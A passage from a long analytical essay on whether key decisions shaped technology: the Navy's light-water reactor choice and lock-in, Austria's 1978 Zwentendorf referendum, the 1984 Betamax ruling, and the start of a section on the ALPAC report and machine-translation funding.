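The opponents tried again at a meeting on 9 July, under a new chairman. During it, a courier brought a letter from the congressional committee on atomic energy, warning against too much emphasis on the Navy. Murray suspected the power industry was behind the letter and insisted on a decision. The commissioners confirmed their choice. In August the laboratories criticised the decision, and the Secretary of the Navy said the Navy wanted no part in the project. Hewlett and Duncan concluded that the decision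 "would color American reactor technology for decades to come."

Rickover's plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Its electricity cost far more than power from coal, but the plant worked and gave Westinghouse, which built the reactor, experience that no maker of a rival design could match.

### Cowan's argument for lock-in

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors came to dominate the market, although experts considered other designs better, largely because the Navy had adopted and developed them early. His argument applies Arthur's theory of increasing returns.

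Suppose that, through learning by doing, each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost of the next one by 10 percent. The first water reactor costs 100 and the first reactor of a rival design costs 90. After eight water reactors, the cost has fallen to about 73, so a utility that wants a plant now will buy a ninth. Building eight plants of the rival design would have lowered its cost to about 66, but nobody has a reason to pay 90 for the first one.

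Early subsidies determined which technology got a head start. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that AEC research accounted for about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war and about a tenth in the early 1960s. Power reactors received an average of about 40 percent of the AEC's share. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for accidents. The department considers the value of that protection very uncertain, but estimates that through 2005 it was worth at least as much as the AEC's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. The law covered every reactor design, so it gave the most help to the one utilities were already buying.

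From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices, promising to deliver them ready to run. The companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, but utilities took the prices as proof that nuclear power had become cheap, and ordered about fifty more plants in 1966 and 1967. General Electric's version, the boiling-water reactor, boils water inside the reactor and sends the steam straight to the turbine. Both companies licensed their designs to manufacturers in Europe and Japan, and the American government offered European buyers cheap loans and enriched fuel.

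The link between learning and cost is the weakest part of the argument, because American plants became several times more expensive as utilities built more of them. Stricter safety rules caused part of the increase, but falling costs cannot explain the lock-in. Lock-in could still have come from the fuel factories, trained operators and safety regulations developed for water reactors, which a utility choosing another design would have had to do without or help create.

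It is also unclear whether light water was inferior. Gas-cooled reactors run hotter and turn about 40 percent of their heat into electricity, against about a third for water reactors. Heavy-water reactors don't need enriched uranium and can refuel while running. But nobody developed either type on the same scale as light water, so what they would have cost is unknown.

### Countries that chose other designs

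Britain, France and Canada started with other types of reactor, partly because they lacked the enrichment plants that the United States had built for its weapons.

| Country | First choice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Gas-cooled, with graphite as moderator | Built a second gas-cooled series from 1965, then one pressurised-water plant; most plans since have used water |
| France | Gas-cooled, with graphite as moderator | Switched to American-licensed pressurised water in 1969 |
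| Canada | Heavy water | Built about twenty in Ontario and exported some; the newest order is for light water |

In 1965 Britain chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) over American water designs. The first station, Dungeness B, did not start up until 1982 and cost more than five times the estimate. In a 1977 article, the economist David Henderson called the AGR and Concorde the two great errors of British technology policy. According to *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a series of posts on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines, the article helped to make both projects bywords for waste.

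The view that water-cooled reactors would have won on cost anyway rests partly on a British comparison. According to Hansard (1980), the official report of parliamentary debates, a minister said that a 1977 industry assessment had found that a pressurised-water plant could cost about 15 percent less than an advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). But by 1977 other countries had built dozens of pressurised-water plants, while Britain had split its AGR orders among three groups of companies with different designs, so none of them learned much from the others. The 15 percent gap is therefore weak evidence of which design would have been cheaper if builders had had equal experience with both.

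France is a better test of how strong the American lead was. It had working gas-cooled reactors, a strong wish for independence and a national atomic agency that wanted to keep its own design. The state electricity company wanted light-water reactors because it expected them to be cheaper, and France adopted them after President de Gaulle, who had backed the French design, left office in 1969. The American lead was therefore strong enough to draw in a country that had started with a different design. Canada's heavy-water reactors performed well and found some foreign buyers, which shows that a determined government could keep another design going, but they never came close to displacing light-water reactors.

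### The new designs of 2025 and 2026

If the early orders locked in light water, a new generation of reactors is a chance to choose a different design. In 2025 Ontario approved the first of four small reactors at Darlington, next to an existing heavy-water station. They are General Electric and Hitachi boiling-water reactors, so Canada's first new reactors in a generation will use ordinary water. The choice did not come from investors comparing designs in a market. *Canada's big nuclear gamble* (2026), a critical blog post from York University, describes an investment by the Williams Treaties First Nations, announced in June 2026, as the project's only independent financial commitment. The federal and provincial governments are funding that too.

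The Canadian engineering company AtkinsRéalis is offering Poland a new heavy-water reactor, the CANDU Monark, at a reported $45 billion to $50 billion for three, according to *Big reactors in small provinces* (2026), from the same blog. But Poland has already picked an American pressurised-water design for its first plant. In Britain, too, all the stations that Soft Machines lists from the 2010s programme were to use water reactors. So will the small reactors that the government chose Rolls-Royce in 2025 to build.

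A few projects do use coolants other than water. TerraPower, an American company, began work in 2024 on a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. It had already delayed the opening by at least two years because the reactor needs uranium enriched to a higher level than water reactors use, and the only commercial supplier was Russian. The lack of a factory to make this fuel elsewhere is a form of lock-in. China has gone further, running a small gas-cooled plant commercially since December 2023 and approving a larger one in 2024, on a site it will share with two pressurised-water reactors.

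These projects suggest that a government willing to pay can build other designs, but that the cost of switching from water-cooled reactors still deters most buyers. A utility ordering a second sodium or gas reactor with its own money would be stronger evidence.

### Verdict on the Navy's choice

The choice of submarine reactor around 1950 was clear-cut, since the Navy tried the main alternative and dropped it. Most of the staff, the laboratories and industry opposed the AEC's 1953 decision, and Murray's persistence seems to have mattered a good deal. But the alternative was a review of designs that included larger reactors cooled by ordinary water. The review might well have picked one of them, since enrichment plants were already running and Westinghouse was already trained.

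Others were also moving toward light water. General Electric was developing its boiling-water reactor, and the Soviet Union built pressurised-water power stations alongside a graphite design of its own. Some countries chose other reactor types and kept to them, France for little more than a decade, Britain for about thirty years and Canada for longer still, so the dominance of light water was not inevitable everywhere. Light water has nonetheless remained dominant despite every later chance to reverse the outcome.

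Light water's dominance is a real case of lock-in, and it probably changed the form nuclear power took, at least outside the United States. Cowan is persuasive about light water's head start, but the Navy's choice was only the first of several decisions that made it dominant. The loss-making contracts of the 1960s and the subsidised exports probably mattered as much. If Rickover had chosen another reactor, light water would most likely still have led in the United States, and gas-cooled reactors would probably have lasted longer in Europe.

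### How a finished plant came to a vote

The plant that Austrians rejected in 1978 was part of the same history, since its German manufacturer's designs went back to an American licence. It was a boiling-water reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres from Vienna. Work started in 1972, and the plant would have supplied about a tenth of Austria's electricity. Two more plants were planned.

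At first few local residents objected to the plant. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* cites surveys from the early 1970s in which more than half of them favoured it and over 30 percent were indifferent. The first large protests were against a reactor planned at Rüthi in Switzerland, a few kilometres from the Austrian province of Vorarlberg. About 20,000 people demonstrated against it. In 1976 the government began an information campaign on nuclear energy, but opponents filled its public meetings and used them to recruit.

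Austria's two large parties usually settled such questions between them, and Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. The People's Party had backed the project from the beginning, but according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, it withdrew its support in 1977. Kreisky's party had enough seats to act alone, but some of its members might have rebelled. In June 1978 he proposed a referendum, which he had previously rejected. Polls showed about 60 percent of voters in favour of the plant.

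Martinovsky (2012), in *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*, gives the final count of the 5 November 1978 referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant as 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour. If 15,035 people, about 0.3 percent of the electorate, had switched from no to yes, the yes side would have won.

| Province | Turnout (percent) | Against the plant (percent) |
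|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 75.8 | 84.4 |
| Tyrol | 44.5 | 65.8 |
| Vienna | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| Burgenland | 68.0 | 40.2 |
| All Austria | 64.1 | 50.5 |

Vorarlberg had about 3 percent of the voters, but its majority against the plant was roughly 86,000 votes, nearly three times the national margin. The rest of Austria voted in favor. People in Vorarlberg had learned to fear reactors during the campaign against Rüthi, a plant the Swiss planned to build near the border, and that plan may have done more to stop Zwentendorf than anything that happened at the site. In the village of Zwentendorf, which had earned a good deal of money from the construction, 55.6 percent voted yes.

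### Whether Austrians were voting on Kreisky

Before the vote, a journalist asked Kreisky whether he might resign if he lost. Kreisky later said he had answered only that anything was conceivable with so uncertain a result, but many voters took this as a threat. This gave conservatives who wanted nuclear power a reason to vote no, and Social Democrats who feared it a reason to vote yes or stay at home.

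According to Martinovsky's summary of a study published in July 1979, some conservatives voted no for party reasons, but many Social Democrats who opposed the plant stayed away, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This contradicts the popular explanation that the conservatives' party votes decided the result. The chairman of the society behind the study was a leading Social Democrat who supported nuclear power and had no obvious reason to play down that popular excuse for the defeat.

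An opinion poll in the summer of 1980 points in the same direction. In PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, Heinz Stockinger, a campaigner from an anti-nuclear group in Salzburg, reports that 52.5 percent of 1,500 people still opposed starting the plant, but 51.4 percent of those certain to vote were in favour. The pollsters explained that many opponents were Social Democrats who would rather stay at home than vote against their party. Stockinger concludes that Kreisky's intervention helped the yes side. Kreisky also believed that the defeat would have been far worse without it, though both men had an interest in that reading.

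The study and the poll are good reasons to doubt that Kreisky's remark lost him the vote, but they can't rule it out, because the margin was so small that an effect no survey could detect could have decided the result.

### Why the ban has lasted

The vote struck down a law authorising the plant but did not prohibit nuclear power. Two legal commentators had pointed out beforehand that the owners might still be entitled to start the plant. Kreisky's party feared that the owners would go to court, so the government drafted a two-line ban, which parliament passed on 15 December 1978. Kreisky did not resign, and in May 1979 he won the largest election victory in his party's history.

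This was an ordinary law that could be repealed, and supporters of the plant tried for years to repeal it. They and their opponents organised rival petitions in 1980, but neither had any effect. The owners meanwhile paid to keep the plant ready to run. In March 1985 they gave up and agreed to wind up the company, according to *After the referendum*, a page on the Zwentendorf plant's website, which puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

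The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Austria and ended the argument over nuclear power there. *Austria*, a chapter on the country's nuclear policy by the political scientist Wolfgang Müller, describes a decade of attempts to reverse the referendum result before opposition became settled. Bayer argues that the parties did more than the protest movement to create that consensus, and that Austrians later remembered 1978 as the moment when they decided against nuclear power. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution.

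The ban was also easy to keep because Austria gets most of its electricity from rivers and can import the rest, some of it from its neighbours' reactors. The utilities built a power station near Zwentendorf that burned coal until 2019.

### Sweden's referendum

Sweden voted on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three proposals on the ballot promised to give up nuclear power eventually. Two of them, which together won about 58 percent of the vote, let the country finish and use twelve reactors first. The third, which won nearly 39 percent, would have closed all reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor.

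Sweden had closed only two reactors by 2010, one in 1999 and one in 2005. That year parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners later shut four more, mostly because the reactors were losing money. Six still run. The government has since removed the limit on the number of reactors and offered state support for new ones. In 2025 Vattenfall, the state-owned power company, narrowed its choice for a new plant to two small designs, both of which use light water.

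Swedes in 1980 were probably at least as worried about reactors as Austrians had been in 1978, yet their vote had a weaker effect. The most likely reason is that Sweden already had six reactors in operation and others nearly complete. Those plants came to supply around half of the country's electricity, and each government that reached a closing date had to replace their output. Austria could abandon Zwentendorf without replacing anything because the plant had never supplied any electricity.

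### What the Austrian vote changed

If Austrians had voted yes in November 1978, the plant would have started in 1979, and its owners might have built a second. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and closed its reactors by 1990. Austria might have done the same, or it might have followed Sweden and kept Zwentendorf running into the 2010s. In either case, Austria would have had at least a decade of nuclear electricity.

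The referendum changed almost nothing outside Austria. Zwentendorf would have added well under 1 percent to the world's nuclear capacity, and the number of reactors worldwide rose from about 250 in 1980 to more than 400 by 1990. Austrian governments have tried and failed to spread their policy. In 2020 Chancellor Sebastian Kurz asked the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia to phase out their reactors, according to The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021). European courts rejected Austria's case against British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C plant. State kindergartens in Vienna still ask parents for permission to give their children iodine tablets in case of an accident at a foreign reactor.

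### Verdict on the referendum

The Austrian vote was extremely close, closer than the American votes on the supersonic airliner, and a win for the other side would have had immediate consequences. If Austria had not rejected the plant, others would not soon have made the same decision with the same effect. Had Kreisky simply started the plant, Three Mile Island would have turned opinion against it within months, but by then Austria, like Sweden, would have had a reactor supplying power. Of the countries that voted later, Sweden still runs six of its twelve reactors and wants more, while Italy closed all of its reactors. Austria's result survived several years of attempts to reverse it, and Chernobyl then made it very hard to undo.

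The 1978 referendum led Austria to abandon nuclear power, and a different vote would probably have put the country on a different path for at least ten years. The abandonment lasted in large part because of Chernobyl, without which a return to nuclear power in the late 1980s would have been quite possible. Nuclear power elsewhere continued as before.

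## The 1984 Supreme Court ruling on video recorders

In the American dispute over home video recorders, the studios lost a case they had seemed to be winning because one Supreme Court justice switched sides. By comparison, about 15,000 voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the Austrian referendum. Technology companies give the January 1984 ruling a great deal of credit. Gary Shapiro, who led the trade association of American electronics makers, called it "the high-water mark for the growth of technology" in the Los Angeles Times' *Betamax Legacy Plays On*.

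People credit the ruling with saving the video recorder and with setting a legal rule that protected later inventions, from music players to cloud computing. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

### The suit against the Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder to American households in 1975. The machine had its own tuner and a timer, so owners could tape a programme while they were out or watching another channel. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in a federal court in California. They asked for damages and for an order that would stop the sale of the machines or make Sony prevent them from taping copyrighted broadcasts.

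The studios argued that Betamax owners infringed copyright and that Sony was responsible because it sold them the means, a theory called contributory infringement. They sought nothing from the people who did the taping, and the only viewer they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm. According to Litman (2015), in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31*, nobody had previously tried to hold a manufacturer liable for what millions of consumers did at home. Congress had just spent twenty years revising copyright law, and Litman thinks its members assumed that personal copying was legal and never imagined such a suit.

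Sony and the studios both surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. Most owners were time-shifting, or taping a programme to watch once later. In the studios' survey, 75 percent used the machine this way at least half the time. In Sony's, 82 percent watched at least as much ordinary television as before. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not mind people taping their games.

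In 1979 the trial court ruled for Sony on every point. It decided that taping free broadcasts at home was fair use, which is copying that the law allows without the owner's permission. It also decided that Sony would not have been liable even if the taping had been illegal, just as a maker of typewriters or cameras is not liable for what buyers do with them.

The federal appeals court for the western states reversed the trial court's ruling in October 1981. It said that fair use covered only "productive" copying, such as quoting a book in a review, and that recorders differed from photocopiers because people bought them mainly to copy television, nearly all of which was under copyright. It sent the case back for the trial court to choose a remedy and suggested that Sony might pay a continuing royalty instead of stopping sales.

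### The votes that moved

The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* on 17 January 1984. Under the rule in Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion, a company may sell copying equipment, even if some buyers infringe copyright with it, as long as the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Stevens gave two reasons why the Betamax qualified. Many copyright owners did not object to time-shifting (recording a programme to watch later), and unauthorised time-shifting was fair use because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them. He added that Congress, not the courts, should decide how far copyright reaches when a new technology changes the market.

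The justices' private papers, which became public after their deaths, show how easily the case could have gone the other way. Project DISCO's *The O’Connor Papers* describes the files of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, which the Library of Congress opened in March 2024. In May 1982 one of her clerks advised against hearing the case, partly because Congress was considering legislation. The Court needs four votes to take a case, and this one got only four, including O'Connor's. If she had followed the advice, the ruling against Sony would have stood, at least until the trial court chose a remedy.

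Another clerk's memo, written before the argument in January 1983, recommended ruling for the studios. O'Connor agreed with the appeals court, writing on the memo that home use "is simply not a productive use". When the justices met after the argument, a majority, including O'Connor, appeared to favour the studios. Justice Harry Blackmun began drafting their opinion, but O'Connor had difficulties with it. She started working with Stevens, who was writing for the other side, and eventually joined him.

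The Court had not settled the case by the summer, so the justices heard it again in October. According to the University of Michigan's *The Betamax Case*, six of them then favoured Sony, including Lewis Powell, but Powell changed sides before the final vote.

Much of this account comes from Jonathan Band, a copyright lawyer who examined Justice Thurgood Marshall's papers on the case. The Los Angeles Times also relied on him. In *Three Decades of Supreme Court Copyright Decisions* (2026), Band draws on eight justices' files and concludes that the outcome was "anything but inevitable". Project DISCO is a blog of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants limits on copyright liability. But anyone can read the documents at the Library of Congress, and nobody seems to dispute that O'Connor changed her mind.

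### Recorder sales before and after the ruling

The industry's figures for sales to dealers and Nielsen's estimates of ownership among households with a television show little sign that the legal threat held back sales of video recorders before 1984. If the ruling saved the recorder, the threat should have had that effect.

| Year | Recorders sold in the US (millions) | Households owning one (percent) |
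|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1981 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1982 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 1983 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 1984 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 1985 | About 11 | 21 |

Sales grew fastest in 1983, when they doubled. The appeals court's judgment against Sony was in force throughout that year, and after the January argument most of the justices were leaning towards the studios. Growth slowed a little in 1984 and slowed further in 1985. Buyers cared more about falling prices and the growing number of films on tape than about a lawsuit that required nothing of them. Retailers and manufacturers may have been more nervous, since they would have had to pay, but they kept ordering machines.

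By the day of the ruling, Americans had bought more than nine million video recorders. Most of the new ones used the rival VHS format, so a judgment against Sony would have affected an industry much larger than Sony itself.

### Ban, royalty or statute

If Sony had lost, the Supreme Court would have sent the case back to the trial court to choose a remedy. The trial court had already called a ban on sales wholly inappropriate, because it would stop people from taping programmes whose owners did not object. The appeals court had proposed a royalty. The studios could have appealed again for a ban, but by then they were earning money from films on tape, which people needed recorders to play. By the late 1980s they earned more from home video than from American cinemas.

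Within weeks of the 1981 ruling, members of Congress introduced bills to legalise home taping. Senator Charles Mathias and Representative Don Edwards proposed instead to legalise it but make manufacturers and importers pay a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, supported the royalty and told a House committee in 1982 that the recorder was to film producers what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. None of these bills passed before the Supreme Court ruled, and afterwards the studios had little bargaining power.

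O'Connor's clerk expected a statute on video recording within two years. That was probably optimistic, given how long Congress had taken to pass the previous copyright revision. But if Sony had lost, legislators would have been under much more pressure, because a tenth of households would have owned a machine that a court had tied to illegal copying. None of the main bills would have banned recorders.

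West Germany had already faced a similar dispute over sound recording. In 1955 its highest civil court decided, in a case involving the manufacturer Grundig, that people who taped music at home needed the copyright owners' permission. Tape recorders stayed on sale, and in 1965 parliament legalised private copying and put a levy on the machines. In 1985 it set the levy at 18 marks for a video recorder, a small fraction of the price, and added a charge on blank tapes. Austria had charged for blank tapes since 1980, France introduced a levy on them in 1985, and Britain considered one but dropped it.

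Recorders became ordinary household goods in all these countries. British law gave no general permission to tape television programmes at home until 1988, yet by 1985 about three in ten British households owned a video recorder, compared with two in ten in the United States. The levies raised money for copyright owners but did not noticeably change what the machines did or how many people bought them.

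In 1992 Congress imposed a royalty of 2 percent of the wholesale price on digital audio recorders and 3 percent on blank digital media. These rates give some idea of what an American royalty on video recorders might have cost. At 2 percent, the royalty on a video recorder with a wholesale price of $400 would have been $8. The studios would have asked for more, and a high royalty could have slowed sales for a few years.

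A settlement might have changed the machine itself. The studios had asked for recorders that could not tape copyrighted broadcasts, and Congress might have required a device that let broadcasters block taping. In 1998 it passed a milder rule, which required new recorders to obey a copy-protection signal on some tapes and pay channels. Owners would have strongly opposed a block on ordinary broadcasts, because it would have removed the main reason people first bought recorders.

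### Music players, file sharing and Grokster

Anyone who sells a product that can copy things may still rely on the rule about substantial lawful uses. The rule's effect depends on which products would have been illegal under the alternatives. The appeals court had accepted that tape recorders and photocopiers were lawful. Blackmun, in dissent, would also have protected a manufacturer if a significant part of the product's use was lawful. Personal computers would have easily passed either test. The difference between the rule and these alternatives matters only for products that people use mostly to infringe.

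Portable music players are a weaker example of the Betamax ruling's influence than they seem. The record industry sued Diamond Multimedia in 1998 over the Rio, an early MP3 player. In 1999 the appeals court that had once ruled against Sony allowed the Rio, mainly because Congress's 1992 law on digital audio recorders did not cover a device that copied from a computer's hard drive. The Betamax ruling played a smaller part. It had helped make private copying seem normal, and the judges added that moving one's own music to a player was like time-shifting. Apple introduced the iPod in 2001.

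Courts later had to decide whether the rule protected file-sharing companies. Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers and kept a central index of the files. In 2001 the same appeals court found that the Betamax rule did not protect Napster, because the company knew of specific infringement and could have blocked it. Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that worked without a central index. Two lower courts ruled for them based on the 1984 decision, because the companies could not see what users did after downloading the program.

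The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in June 2005. It held that a company which promotes its product as a way to infringe copyright is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever lawful uses the product has. The two companies had courted former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising as people copied more. The justices did not revise the Betamax rule. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues doubted that it would have protected the companies, while Stephen Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor, thought it would have. Grokster shut down that November.

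These cases gave engineers a reason to design products so that the seller had no continuing control over users. This small change in the technology's form owes something to Stevens's point that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. The change did not determine whether people shared files. They moved to other networks after Grokster closed, and later to licensed streaming services.

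The rule also protected companies less than its admirers suggest. Litman writes that copyright owners have sued some new businesses into bankruptcy before a court could decide whether those businesses were legal. SonicBlue, which by then owned the Rio, went bankrupt in 2003 while studios and television networks were suing it over ReplayTV, a digital recorder that could skip advertisements automatically.

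### The Cablevision ruling and investment in cloud computing

One study has tried to estimate the value of a ruling of this kind. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Cablevision Decision Has Implications For Cloud Computing, Online Advertising* (2009) describes a recorder that Cablevision, an American cable company, announced in March 2006. Customers would operate it from home, but the company would keep their recordings on its own computers. Television and film companies sued and won in 2007. In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision, and in June 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Lawyers at the time thought the appeals court's ruling also made it legally safer to run other services that store customers' files remotely, now known as cloud computing.

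In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (2011), Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether investors agreed. He collected data on venture capital investments (money put into young companies in return for part ownership) in 243 cloud computing companies. He measured cloud companies' share of all venture capital going to information technology and used the European Union, where the ruling had no force, as the comparison group. He applied the difference-in-differences method that Dugoua used for CFC substitutes.

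| | Before the ruling (2006 to mid-2008) | After (mid-2008 to 2010) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.19 percent | 6.35 percent | 3.16 points |
| European Union | 1.17 percent | 1.76 percent | 0.59 points |

The American share rose by 2.57 points more than the European one. Lerner calculated that this was worth about $730 million over two and a half years. Six other versions gave results from $728 million to nearly $1.3 billion, including $779 million when the comparison was with the rest of the world instead of the European Union. The average of all seven was $936 million. He also found no similar American gain among internet companies in general, which suggests the effect was specific to cloud computing.

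The dollar amounts behind these shares are less impressive. American cloud investment rose 41 percent, from an average of $131.0 million a quarter to $184.7 million, while European investment rose 27 percent, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. If the American figure had also grown 27 percent, it would have reached about $167 million. The ruling's effect would be about $18 million a quarter, or $180 million in total, a fifth of Lerner's average.

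The gap arises because venture investment in information technology fell during the financial crisis, which became acute a month after the ruling. Lerner's method assumes that cloud investment would also have fallen without the ruling. In one version the estimated effect is $119 million a quarter, so without the ruling American cloud investment would have dropped to about $66 million, half its earlier level. Such a drop is hard to believe in an industry that was just taking off.

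Europe is also a weak comparison group, because at $7 million a quarter one large deal could shift the average. The check on internet companies can be read as evidence that the two markets were diverging for reasons unrelated to copyright, since these companies' share of investment rose by almost 12 points in Europe and only about 3 in the United States.

The most important limit on Lerner's result is that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he added companies that sell software, hardware or computing platforms as a service over the internet. He expected this, because such companies seldom handle other people's copyrighted material. But they are a large part of what most people mean by cloud computing, so the result, if it holds, applies to a much narrower group of companies that store customers' media and files.

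The CCIA paid for the study, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) lists Google and Microsoft among the CCIA's members. Lerner disclosed the funding and reported the result that limits his conclusion. He also claimed that the added investment was equivalent to $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary corporate research. That claim depends on earlier work on manufacturing patents from the 1980s and early 1990s and is much more speculative.

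The Cablevision ruling probably encouraged some investment, but the study cannot show how much. The ruling also did not settle the law for long. Aereo, a company that let customers watch broadcast television online, relied on the decision when it gave each viewer a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014. The case revived the worry that a ruling against one television service could threaten innovation in the cloud more widely. *The Aereo dilemma and copyright in the cloud* (Horten, 2014) discusses this worry.

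### Verdict

The Supreme Court decided the Betamax case by a single vote. Justice O'Connor cast the deciding vote both to hear the case and on its outcome, and she had first meant to rule the other way.

The video recorder would very likely have survived if Sony had lost. Courts or Congress would probably have imposed a modest royalty within a few years, as parliaments in several European countries did. Recorders ended up in most homes in countries with levies, in countries without them, and in Britain, where home taping had no clear legal basis. The ruling decided who paid whom but did not change the course of the technology.

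The claim about later technologies is stronger, though harder to test. No other court or legislature was about to adopt such a generous rule, and European countries with private copying levies took a different approach. The rule has never been overturned, though the justices narrowed its reach in the 2005 case. One reason it has lasted, according to Litman, is that within ten years consumers and businesses had built their habits around the idea that personal copying was legal, which is a kind of lock-in. Still, music players and cloud services spread in Europe too. The evidence supports at most a modest change in the form these technologies took, with some companies designing their products around the rule and some investors more willing to fund them.

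## Two government reports blamed for halting AI research, 1966 and 1973

Technology companies credit the Betamax ruling with letting new products go ahead, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) blame two reports for stopping research. They say an American committee's report ended research on machine translation in 1966, and a British mathematician's report ended most British AI research in 1973. Researchers later named such collapses of funding and confidence "AI winters", and usually date one to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s.

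### What the American committee found

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science then funded about a decade of machine translation research. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966.

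The committee first asked whether the government was short of translations and decided that it was not. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee then compared that service with an Air Force unit in Ohio, where people corrected a computer's translations by hand. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words and took an average of 109 days per document. The federal service charged $16 per thousand English words, which works out to slightly more per thousand Russian words because English needs more words than Russian, and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

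Machine translations were also harder to read. In tests on physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation and worked 21 percent more slowly. Correcting the machine translations narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 percent.

ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved useful machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It recommended better tools for human translators, such as computer-compiled glossaries for each document. Before publication, some of the Academy's reviewers feared that officials would take the findings as a reason to stop all research on language and computers. Pierce therefore added a request that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

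John Hutchins, the main historian of machine translation, accepts that the translations were poor, but in *ALPAC* (1996) he criticizes the comparison that made them look hopeless. The committee printed the output of four systems beside the much more readable sentences of 1954, without mentioning that two of the four were still prototypes or that the 1954 program could handle little beyond the sentences chosen for it. The committee also considered only the needs of American officials and scientists reading Russian.

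### Funding before and after the report

ALPAC listed the agencies' grants, so readers can check whether the agencies were already losing interest. The table gives the Air Force's spending by financial year and the NSF's total grants by grant date.

| Year | Air Force ($ million) | NSF ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
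| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |

The Air Force cut its support by more than half between 1959 and 1962. Its support jumped in 1964 but fell back to $0.68 million in 1965. The CIA stopped supporting Georgetown, the best-known project, in 1963. Hutchins adds that projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard universities had also closed before the committee reported. But the NSF more than doubled its grants between 1961 and 1964, so the committee is more likely to have changed the NSF's plans than any other agency's. Pierce was asking the NSF for more money than it had spent in any of these years, but for a different kind of research.

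ALPAC put total spending at about $20 million over ten years, a figure people still repeat. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer. ALPAC's total includes $1.4 million for linguistic research not really about translation, a lot of Air Force computer equipment, and $59,000 for the committee itself.

A few American projects carried on after the report. Nelson (1967), a news reporter for *Science*, named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA as places still doing such work. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975. But Hutchins finds that substantial government funding did not return for about twenty years, and that researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in the subject.

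### Translation systems after 1966

The Air Force never stopped using machine translation. In 1970 it adopted Systran, a system built by Peter Toma, who had worked at Georgetown. Hutchins thinks one of the four bad translations that ALPAC printed came from an ancestor of Systran. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976. Its officials needed documents in several languages, and many could accept a rough translation.

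Canada had an even stronger reason to continue, because its government works in English and French. Researchers at the University of Montreal built Météo, which from 1977 translated the public weather forecasts. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so the program rarely had to handle unexpected text. Groups in France, West Germany and Japan also kept working.

All these systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. None could translate ordinary text well without heavy correction or a narrow subject. A different approach came from IBM in the late 1980s, when a group of speech recognition researchers treated translation as a problem of probability. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

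P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, and it favours fluent English. P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*, and it favours the right meaning. The program estimated the first from a large amount of English text and the second from sentences that already existed in both languages, so nobody had to write a grammar.

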